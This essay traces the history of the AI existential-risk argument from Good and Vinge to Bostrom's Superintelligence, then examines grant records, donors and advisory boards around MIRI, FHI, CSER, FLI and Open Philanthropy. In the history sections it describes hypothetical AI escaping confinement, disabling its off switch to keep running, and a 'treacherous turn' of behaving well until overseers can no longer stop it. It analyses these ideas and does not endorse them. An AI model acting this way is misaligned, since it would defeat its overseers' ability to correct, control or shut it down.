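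Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is hopeful. It begins by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good nearly always omit that sentence. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and people who quote him tend to omit that condition too. Although MIRI works on AI risk, its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before the condition.

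Good's less famous writings are closer to the later narrative. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 text in which Good wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good wrote that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should probably read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent a machine takeover. Barrat got the note from Good's former assistant.

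Good described the intelligence explosion in a 1959 text, so the idea is older than Barrat suggests. Barrat traces it to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network, and to talks Good gave two years later. Good's famous paper did grow out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's argument, including its condition, but complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools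 of rabbits.

Vinge doubted that anyone could control a machine more intelligent than humans. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to his release. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous models. For the same reason, he thought laws against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first. He considered human extinction a possible result, but was not sure it was the most frightening one.

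In April 2000 the argument reached a much larger readership when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's alarm began in 1998 with a conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He then read Kurzweil's new book, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. From the roboticist Hans Moravec he took a comparison with South America's marsupials, which died out after better competitors arrived from the north. Robots might similarly price people out of the matter, energy and space they need to live.

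Joy feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines mainly because they could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. This worried him more than machine intelligence did. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up certain kinds of research as the United States had given up biological weapons.

| Text | Machines escape control | Machines improve themselves | Humanity dies out | Why machines would do harm |
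|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Yes | Partly, by conversing | Absent | No reason given |
| Wiener, 1960 | Yes, through speed | They learn, but without a runaway | Absent, though a nation might | They pursue a badly stated purpose |
| Good, 1965 | Possible | Yes, explosively | Absent here, present in 1959 | No reason given |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Possible | By analogy with how people treat animals |
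| Joy, 2000 | Yes, through dependence or competition | They make evolved copies | Possible or likely | They compete for resources or multiply unchecked |

Kurzweil (2000) replied that Joy's warnings were not entirely new and had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility. If he was right, an argument could go unnoticed for years until a well-known person repeated it.

### The Extropian list and two changes of mind

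The Extropians disliked Joy's remedy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, their co-founder Max More admired Joy's courage in stating his fears but accused him of a "public show of ignorance" about people who had been thinking about these technologies for years. Many of those people were on the Extropians' email list, which began in 1991. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the Extropians included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and people who later helped start cryptocurrency. Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler later worked at FHI.

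The list's members agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the archive that Muehlhauser and a LessWrong contributor, Wei Dai, put online in 2012 begins in 1996. Muehlhauser believes that members first proposed many ideas there that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The first person to publish an idea may therefore have been writing up a group discussion.

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and said so in essays he wrote as a teenager in the 1990s. He reasoned that if there was a true morality, a mind much cleverer than any human would discover it and act on it, and if there was none, nothing would be lost. He therefore saw no need to give the machine good values, and he helped to found the Singularity Institute on this basis in 2000.

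*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to roughly 2000 to 2003 and lists the blog posts that describe it. Yudkowsky says he started thinking about a machine's goals only as a precaution, in case his theory of morality was wrong. Through this work, he gradually became convinced that a machine pursues whatever goals its design gives it, and that more intelligence makes it better at achieving them but doesn't give it a conscience. He concluded that his original plan might have killed everyone if it had worked.

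Yudkowsky wrote those posts in 2008, when a story of honest conversion suited him. But *Creating Friendly AI*, which he published in 2001, confirms that he was working on the problem of goals by then. The change also went against the purpose for which his first backers had funded the institute, so their money is unlikely to have prompted it. It may, less flatteringly, reflect a habit of overconfidence, which would be a reason to discount his forecasts in either direction. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grew from the impression that "some dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" had guided him at each stage of his career, although its author came to doubt that so broad a claim was defensible.

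Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, did not reverse himself in this way. He kept its hopes but added a list of things that could spoil them. According to Ough, Bostrom's early work on existential risk described nanotechnology and machine intelligence as dangers because they might interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. The 2002 paper introduced the general category of existential risk and the example of the machine that turns the solar system into a computer.

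A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips. It converts first the Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". The goal is deliberately silly. Bostrom saw no reason why a brilliant mind should outgrow such an aim, though people might expect it to.

*Astronomical Waste*, also from 2003, calculates the lives lost by delaying space settlement. It argues for reducing existential risk in general and does not explain how a machine would get out of control. Bostrom wrote both papers before FHI was founded in 2005 with a gift from James Martin.

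### Reasons for harm, and a sceptical panel

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume whose subjects ranged from asteroids to totalitarianism. Yudkowsky wrote two of its chapters. One was about biases that distort people's judgement of disasters. For example, people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember one like it, so they may underestimate the risk of extinction, which nobody can remember.

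In the other chapter, on AI, Yudkowsky argued that human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so people go wrong when they predict a machine's behaviour by imagining what they would do. A machine could kill people without hating them, because it may have another use for their atoms. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average and grows if it causes slightly more, though the underlying physics is the same. An AI might likewise seem to make little progress until each improvement led, on average, to more than one other.

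One of Yudkowsky's targets was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to make machines love people by teaching them to recognise human happiness in faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might satisfy this goal by filling space with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard disputed this reading of his proposal, but the two later agreed about much of the danger. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) placed Yudkowsky "at the forefront of warning" about it and argued that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so machines should learn them statistically. By then Hibbard listed MIRI as one of his affiliations, so his account of Yudkowsky's role is not independent.

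Also in 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives*, which explained why very different goals could lead to the same dangerous behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that keeps running, protects its goal from alteration, improves itself and acquires resources. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects to win 100 games if it stays on and none if its owner switches it off today, which has a probability of 10%. It can expect 90 wins if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables the switch, assuming that takes the time of one game, so it will disable the switch. Hibbard accepts the problem but prefers to call such behaviour "unintended instrumental actions", which seems a better name than "drives" because the robot has no urge to survive.

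The argument depends on the machine being able to foresee the switch and reach it, and most AI researchers thought such machines were far away. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

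According to the panel's interim report, its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, and they thought that futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and neglected more immediate problems. They favoured more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. So the mainstream of the field had heard the argument years before the large donations and had mostly not accepted it. This counts against defenders' claim that the argument won people over on its merits, although the panel's members were judging how likely the danger was from the machines of 2009.

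### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these ideas into a single argument. He wrote it at FHI, so donors' money helped support the book, but most of the ideas were in print before FHI existed or came from people who did not work there.

The chain begins with the claim that people can probably build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom considers several routes, including copying a brain into software and improving human biology; Vinge had a similar list in 1993. The next claim is that progress beyond the human level could be very fast. This is Good's explosion, but Bostrom tries to fill the gap in it with a formula:

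rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve further. Suppose the system does most of this work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², and intelligence would in theory become infinite within a finite time. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Nobody could measure recalcitrance in 2014, and the AAAI panel's doubts amount to a guess that it is high. Bostrom thought a slow transition less likely than one lasting between hours and a few years.

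If the transition is fast, the leading project may get so far ahead that its machine can take control of the world before a rival catches up. Bostrom calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage". Muehlhauser found a similar idea in a 1966 book by a writer named Cade, who predicted that nations would have to hand decisions to machines or submit to nations that had done so, until one central authority ruled the Earth. There is no sign that Bostrom got the idea from Cade.

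Bostrom next argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he calls the "orthogonality thesis". Yudkowsky believed the opposite in the 1990s but wrote something very close to it in 2008. Bostrom then argues that machines with different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources, an argument he credits Omohundro with pioneering. Together the two claims imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would probably treat humanity as an obstacle or a source of material.

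Bostrom argues that a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not limit the machine, because it could never be quite certain it had counted correctly and might go on acquiring resources to check. He also argues that testing would not be enough, because a machine that understood its position would behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once they could no longer stop it. He calls this a "treacherous turn". Muehlhauser notes that Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) already had a program that fakes its own death to gather power in secret.

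The last part of the book is about control. People can try to limit what the machine can do, for example by confining it, though Bostrom shares many of Vinge's doubts about this. They can also try to give it the right goals, which is Wiener's problem of purpose. Since nobody can write out human values in full, Bostrom takes seriously Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Either method has to work before the first superintelligence exists, because there may be no second attempt.

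Bostrom's own contribution was mainly to put the steps in order and answer objections to each. The weakness of this design is that the probabilities of the steps multiply. If a reader gave each of five steps an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about 33% (0.8⁵). That is far too low for the conclusion to be the default outcome, as Bostrom describes it, but also far too high to ignore.

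### Descent, or ancestry claimed later

Some of the borrowing is documented. Vinge quoted Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins the Singularity Institute's case with Good's 1965 proposal and also cites Vinge. In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced by Bookmate, Bostrom writes that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects" of the scenario. It is less clear whether Turing influenced Good. Barrat reports that the two talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, but there is no record of those conversations, and Good said that neural networks had prompted him to write his paper.

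Wiener's influence on the existential-risk argument is more doubtful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces today's talk of existential risk back to cybernetics and quotes Wiener's warning about the dominance of the machine. The quotation replaces Wiener's words "foreseen by Butler" with an ellipsis, which makes the idea look more like his own than he claimed. Wiener's article is not on the timeline that Muehlhauser compiled with research assistants while running the Singularity Institute. Another LessWrong contributor later came across the article and was "struck by the strong overlap" with the site's own discussions, according to *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*. This surprise is a sign that those discussions may not have drawn on the article. Stuart Russell made Wiener's sentence about purpose famous only after the argument had taken shape.

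In the comments under Muehlhauser's timeline, Wei Dai asked whether compiling it had been worth the time. Another reader guessed that it might "signal to the casual reader" that serious publications went back many decades. Muehlhauser answered that it would reduce hero worship and help to show how often people reach these conclusions independently. He added that he had found no good ideas in the old literature that he had not already met elsewhere. Other writers may have passed those ideas on to him, or his contemporaries may have come up with them again.

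If later writers reached Wiener's conclusions independently, that would help the institutes' defenders more than if they had taken them from him, because two people reaching a conclusion separately is better evidence for it than one copying the other. Wiener warned about uncontrollable machines and badly stated purposes without wanting a posthuman future, which is evidence against the TESCREAL thesis as an explanation of the fear itself.

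By 1970 Good had described an intelligence explosion, the possibility of extermination, the importance of the machine's aims and the difficulty of switching it off, but few people took notice. By 2014 machine learning was advancing quickly, FHI could pay people to work on the subject, and famous readers were recommending Bostrom's book. Any of these could explain why the idea spread in the 2010s, and the texts and their publication dates are not evidence for one over the others.

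## Grant and donation records

If money explains why the old idea of AI existential risk spread in the 2010s, it should have gone to people who promoted the idea shortly before it spread. Donors and institutes have published the dates, amounts and recipients of most large gifts made after 2014. The earlier record is thinner, partly because of American tax law. A charity such as the Singularity Institute files a yearly return, but the public copy omits its donors' names. A private foundation has to list the grants it makes, so its gifts leave a public record that personal gifts may not.

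### Before the large gifts

Thiel and Tallinn both gave to the Singularity Institute, a charity that feared AGI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call Thiel the institute's lead donor but give no amounts for either man. They report that this tie led to Yudkowsky introducing Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, the first company whose stated mission was to build AGI, and that Thiel became its first investor.

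The gifts cannot have been very large by later standards, because the institutes were small. According to a 2017 estimate, MIRI's budget for 2014 was about $950,000 and FHI's was about $800,000, and there was almost no other spending on AI risk that year. The field therefore probably never spent more than $2 million a year while Yudkowsky and Bostrom were developing the argument in their writings, up to and including *Superintelligence*.

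FHI's first money came from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and become a writer about the future. In 2005 he gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift at the time. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that only a small portion went to FHI, enough to employ a few people for three years.

Martin was already planning to fund research about the future when Bostrom heard about it from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Former FHI staff say Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013, so he can no longer confirm either account. In both, Martin had chosen the broad subject and Bostrom persuaded him to include existential risk.

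Outside the technology circle, FHI also took money from a reinsurance company and, for its early work on enhancement, from the European Union. According to Ough, FHI largely wound down the enhancement work in the early 2010s, when its staff turned to AI. That turn came several years before Musk's gift, which suggests that donors from the technology industry did not set FHI's agenda. Researchers can choose a subject in the hope of attracting donors, but AI risk had very few donors in 2010.

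### How FLI divided Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn alone paid for it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI spent about 5% of that year's $2.9 million, or roughly $145,000, on conferences, mostly the one in Puerto Rico. Musk took part and soon afterwards promised FLI $10 million for research.

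In the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Musk gave a different reason, saying that leading AI researchers thought safety was important and that he agreed with them. He was referring to the people who had signed FLI's open letter. He had already warned about AI in public, so their signatures cannot have first caused his worry, but they may have convinced him that respectable scientists would take the money.

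About 300 researchers and teams applied to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for a total of $105 million, roughly 15 times what it awarded. FLI had planned to distribute $6 million of Elon Musk's money in the first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its grant also helped FLI work around Musk's requirement that his money be paid out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made one-year and two-year projects hard to fund.

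The published figures for this one programme differ so much that a careless reader could easily count the same money twice.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $11 million | Musk's $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's grant, rounded |
| $10 million | Musk's gift |
| $7.1 million | FLI's total for the 37 first-round grants in its annual report |
| $6.7 million | The sum of the 37 amounts listed in the same report |
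| $6.5 million | FLI's total for the same round on a later page |
| $2.9 million | Everything FLI spent in 2015, including the first instalments of the grants |

Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution add up to $7.19 million, so the $7.1 million figure may be closer to the amount available than to the amount the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the lowest first-round total.

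By far the largest grant was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes what must be the same grant as £1 million for FHI and CSER together. Musk's money thus passed through one institute to reach two others, including CSER, which had introduced him as its adviser when it welcomed his gift in January (CSER, 2015).

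MIRI received $299,310 for two projects. Smaller amounts went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality and a summer school on rationality. Together with the funding for Bostrom's centre, these grants total $2.2 million, about a third of the $6.7 million. It is uncertain which grants belong in this total, because some people with ties to the same circle are listed under their universities. Paul Christiano, for example, received $50,000 as a researcher at Berkeley.

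The other two-thirds went mainly to academic computer scientists. Stuart Russell received the largest of these grants, $342,727, for work on value alignment. Several others funded work on problems that also matter to people who don't worry about extinction: checking the software of cars and other physical machines, getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and protecting the financial system. Only two of the 37 project titles mention superintelligence, and those two projects received $350,000 in total.

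Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, received $200,000 to study how a system can behave cautiously in situations its designers did not foresee. Six years earlier, the society's panel had been generally sceptical about loss of control. Ordinary software has the same problem with unforeseen situations, so the grant doesn't mean that he or the society had changed their minds about extinction. FLI could still present leading scientists as part of a movement for "beneficial AI", a phrase broad enough to cover both Dietterich's project and MIRI's.

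Open Philanthropy wanted that breadth. In its account, this was the first set of grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into the subject, and it hoped applicants would feel their time had been well spent. It also reported problems. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams at leading universities withdrew, possibly for that reason. Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress, had fewer projects than Open Philanthropy thought it should. It also heard from applicants who were worried about who sat on the review panel.

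Open Philanthropy found that FLI had led it to overestimate how many first-round proposals were very strong. FLI had an incentive to do so, since it was both asking for money and advising on how to spend it. One of Open Philanthropy's main reservations was a fear that attention to AI risk would lead to "counterproductive regulation", but it expected its grant to make that less likely, so it was not trying to frighten governments into acting in 2015.

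### Open Philanthropy's first three years

In March 2015, Open Philanthropy made AI a priority within its work on global catastrophes, after its leaders had spent years doubting the case for doing so. Its recorded giving on AI risk then grew very quickly, but each year a single large grant made up most of the total.

| Year | Total | Largest grant | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 million | $1.19 million to FLI | Nothing |
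| 2016 | $6.56 million | About $5.6 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | About $1 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $30 million to OpenAI | $13.2 million |

Based on the totals, giving seems to have grown more than sixfold between 2016 and 2017. Excluding the largest grant in each year, it grew even faster, from about $1 million to $13.2 million. Excluding only the OpenAI grant would make the 2017 total about twice the 2016 total, but that comparison is unfair because it still counts the largest 2016 grant.

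Grant totals also count money in the year it was awarded, even if it was spent later. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, so counting by payment would put only $10 million of that grant in 2017 and reduce Open Philanthropy's total for the year to $23.2 million at most. The estimate that put MIRI and FHI at less than $2 million in 2014 put the whole field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million. This is much lower than Open Philanthropy's total because the estimate counts yearly budgets and, for OpenAI, includes only the safety team, at $450,000. Even by this narrow count, spending had risen about fivefold in three years, which is the best support in the records for Weiss-Blatt's claim that money inflated the idea.

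### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its grant to OpenAI at length because the grant was large. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this influence than from OpenAI's use of the money. It knew that OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable, and it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's founding idea of distributing AI as widely as possible.

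Open Philanthropy's reasoning depended on an uncertain forecast. It thought that if AI able to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than organisations that only studied the risks. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. The page also cites the concern of OpenAI's leaders about the risks as evidence that they shared Open Philanthropy's values. Talk of danger therefore helped OpenAI to get $30 million, which gives some support to the view that such talk serves the industry.

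The page ends with disclosures about personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Christiano had also received a grant in the 2015 round, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy in its review of the first applications.

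These ties extended to the advice Open Philanthropy relied on. It based its judgement that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates for a partnership "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. The advisers may have been right, and a funder would have struggled to find experts with no connection to its grantees, because in 2017 few people knew both AI research and the arguments about its dangers. But an outsider can't tell how much their advice reflected their knowledge and how much it reflected their stake in OpenAI.

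Campos and Schiff describe a continuing argument over the grant's effect. Some people who worry about AI think the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so brought the danger closer. Moskovitz and others reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly earlier or from other sources, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over safety. Neither side can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant.

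### Smaller grants and a wrong total for CHAI

MIRI received far less than OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017, after an earlier grant of $500,000. The new grant provided $1.25 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's planned spending for 2017. On its OpenAI page, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often reluctant to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding, and that this concerned it more with its other grantees in the field than with OpenAI.

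One published article gives a total of $211 million for CHAI, the research centre Russell leads at Berkeley, but the grants database supports a total of only about $18 million. Open Philanthropy helped to start CHAI in August 2016 with about $5.6 million and later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records another $403,890, granted in July 2017 for another charity to hire people who would assist CHAI.

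This sum may omit other small grants, but they could not account for a gap of more than $190 million. The $211 million figure for CHAI is therefore almost certainly a mistake. It would also be almost two-thirds of the $330 million that, according to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023.

### A dataset of the whole field

A dataset published in July 2026 attempts to record the whole history of AI safety, with 323 events and 129 people and organisations from 2005 to June 2026. Each row gives one event, its year, its source, any amount involved and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler gathered most of the events from announcements, research papers, tax filings and government pages, and used programs to collect the yearly totals of two funds.

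The compiler separately counts itemised grants, funders' yearly totals, investments in companies, and pledges or budgets. Adding them together would count many dollars twice. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants come to $177 million, but its yearly totals come to about $305 million, because the itemised list includes only some of its grants. Across all funders, the list contains 79 grants worth $764 million.

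Almost none of that $764 million falls before 2014, while about $128 million falls between 2014 and 2019. Martin's gift, FHI's European grant and Thiel's donations all date from the years in which the dataset has almost no money, so the totals don't show that large donors created the field out of nothing. The compiler warns that the event counts measure what the project collected, not everything that happened, and the same caution applies to its early money. The dataset has only nine events for 2005 to 2013, and the compiler researched recent years in much more detail.

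Two Open Philanthropy grants account for $85 million of the $128 million, or about two-thirds. One went to OpenAI, which worked mainly on building AI. The other, $55 million in 2019, went to found a centre at Georgetown University that works on technology and national security policy. Neither recipient existed mainly to warn people about extinction, so most of the decade's recorded money did not directly fund the AI risk narrative.

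According to the dataset, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain, the United States and other countries began to set up AI safety institutes. This must refer to recent funding, because itemised grants from philanthropists over the whole period ($415 million) still exceed those from governments ($339 million). The two categories are also not directly comparable, because about three-quarters of the government money consists of announced programme budgets, some covering four or five years, which governments may not have spent. Open Philanthropy also provided $5 million of the $20 million for the American programme, which the National Science Foundation runs.

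Governments began to fund this work on a large scale only after ChatGPT had made AI a public concern, so they cannot have started the narrative of existential risk. Their spending shows that institutions that do not need Moskovitz's or Tallinn's money now consider the subject worth funding, although "AI safety" in a government budget often means cybersecurity or reliable software.

### Weiss-Blatt's half-billion

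Weiss-Blatt's first published total for what she calls the AI existential risk ecosystem was $500 million, and a later one was $883 million. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks, she explains that both used public data without FLI's $665 million, and that including it would raise them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Buterin gave FLI that money in cryptocurrency in 2021, and his gift was more than 60 times the size of Musk's.

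The total of more than $1 billion that Fortune (2025) reported is added correctly, but it combines money that donors have granted to many recipients with money that one charity, FLI, has received. FLI passes some of its money on, so counting both Buterin's gift and FLI's later grants would count the same dollars twice. By mid-2026 the July dataset listed $39 million in itemised grants from FLI, so most of the $665 million had not yet appeared as grants to others. The total is a fair description of donations, but it overstates how much researchers and campaigners had received.

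Other records allow a rough estimate of how much of her original half-billion dollars dates from the 2010s. Open Philanthropy's totals for 2015 to 2017 add up to about $51 million, a tenth of it. The dataset's $128 million for 2014 to 2019 is about a quarter, if her list covers roughly the same kinds of recipient. Adding Buterin's gift to her total lowers that share to about 11%. Most of the money in the larger total can't explain how the idea became famous, because it arrived after *Superintelligence*, the open letters and Musk's warnings.

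Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX launched a charitable fund in February 2022 and pledged about $160 million. The fund gave money to AI safety before FTX collapsed that November, with estimates ranging from about $19 million, for the grants it named, to about $32 million. Recipients had to return some of this money. Counting pledges instead of grants would overstate the fund's support for AI safety several times over.

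### A few donors and what their money favoured

Even after these corrections, most of the philanthropic funding came from a very small number of fortunes. In the July 2026 dataset, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, account for 77% of itemised grants from philanthropists. Replacing Open Philanthropy's itemised grants with its yearly totals would raise the share to about 83%. Some apparently separate funders depend on the same sources. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy.

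Such concentrated funding lets a few people decide which version of an idea grows. Campos and Schiff think Open Philanthropy expressed its "strategic preferences and ideology" through its funding in many ways. They describe influence shifting in 2015 and 2016 from the circle around MIRI towards effective altruists such as Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. MIRI expected a sudden leap in machine intelligence and thought controlling it would be extremely hard. The newcomers expected more gradual progress and thought experiments on real systems could make AI safer.

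Open Philanthropy continued to support MIRI, which held the most frightening view of AI risk, but in 2017 it committed eight times as much to OpenAI. Rich donors who wanted to create fear would be expected to give the most to MIRI. As the largest funder, Open Philanthropy probably did influence what people in the field believed, but it seems to have made the prevailing view less pessimistic. That view also suited AI companies, because it let them present building advanced AI as part of making it safe.

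Grant records leave out donors' investments, such as Thiel's stake in DeepMind and Moskovitz's part in the $124 million that investors put into Anthropic in 2021. Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy published personal relationships such as those around the OpenAI grant, but since then it has normally recorded them only internally. Grantees, including FLI and OpenAI, often checked its grant pages before publication. Private details of some other gifts, including Musk's funding of OpenAI and the donations of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, became public through lawsuits and government releases.

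## Boards, conferences and open letters

Donors and thinkers in this circle also held positions in one another's organisations and met at the same few conferences. Outsiders can check these ties more easily than private gifts, because institutes publicise their boards and speakers. But the ties are easy to misread, since a board member may run the institute or may only have let it use their well-known name.

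### How CSER got its famous advisers

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and began giving to the Singularity Institute. By 2011 he was spending much of his time trying to convince other people of the danger from AI. At a conference in Copenhagen that year he shared a taxi with the philosopher Huw Price, who asked what he did these days. Hebden (2015) reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that Price was startled to meet someone so successful in computing who took the danger seriously.

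Price later spoke to Rees, who had long been interested in threats to humanity, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, where the three men met and agreed to set up CSER. If Price remembered correctly, Yudkowsky's writing worried Tallinn, and Tallinn then got Price interested. Rees already had his own worries, which covered more than AI, and he led CSER to take on engineered organisms and climate change as well.

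CSER had famous advisers before it had researchers. Beckstead (2014) records in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* that CSER had started with £60,000 from Tallinn and had not yet begun its research programmes. Its top priority was to raise money for them, and its second was to widen its network, partly by adding influential people to its advisory boards. Ó hÉigeartaigh was then managing both FHI and CSER, and Beckstead, who interviewed him, also worked at FHI.

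Price told Hebden that CSER had chosen very well-respected advisers "to counter any perception of flakiness". The advisers may have been sincere, but CSER picked them partly for their fame, so their presence is poor evidence of how many eminent scientists shared its concerns. Fame did not bring in much money, and Ó hÉigeartaigh called it a misconception that a university will pay for a centre because famous people founded it.

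### Who held which role around 2015

CSER's first list of outside advisers, preserved in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, included Bostrom and Tegmark. Hawking and Russell had joined them by May 2014, according to the University of Cambridge (2014), and Musk joined later. FLI's scientific advisory board had much the same membership. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists Hawking, Musk, Rees and Bostrom among its members in January 2015. Russell was also a member, and the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2016) calls him "FLI's Stuart Russell".

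A MIRI brochure from about 2015 lists Russell and Bostrom as research advisers and Tegmark as a general adviser. It does not list Thiel, although he had joined the Singularity Institute's advisory board in 2006, according to *Thiel Foundation*, a page on the Live Forever Club's longevity website. The same page puts his foundation's gifts to the institute at more than $1.6 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation and Tallinn among its main donors.

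DeepMind had investors rather than donors. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, owned about 27% of its shares (4,490,487 of 16,406,358) when Google bought the company in January 2014. Musk owned about 3%, and Tallinn's investment fund about 1%. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* says at the start that the fund had more shares than all three founders, but its own figures show that the fund had more than any one of them and fewer than the three together, who owned 31%.

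The table below includes offices held around 2015 and gifts and investments made by the end of that year. Founders Fund's stake counts as Thiel's.

| | FHI | CSER | FLI | MIRI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | – | Founder, funder | Founder, funder | Funder | Investor |
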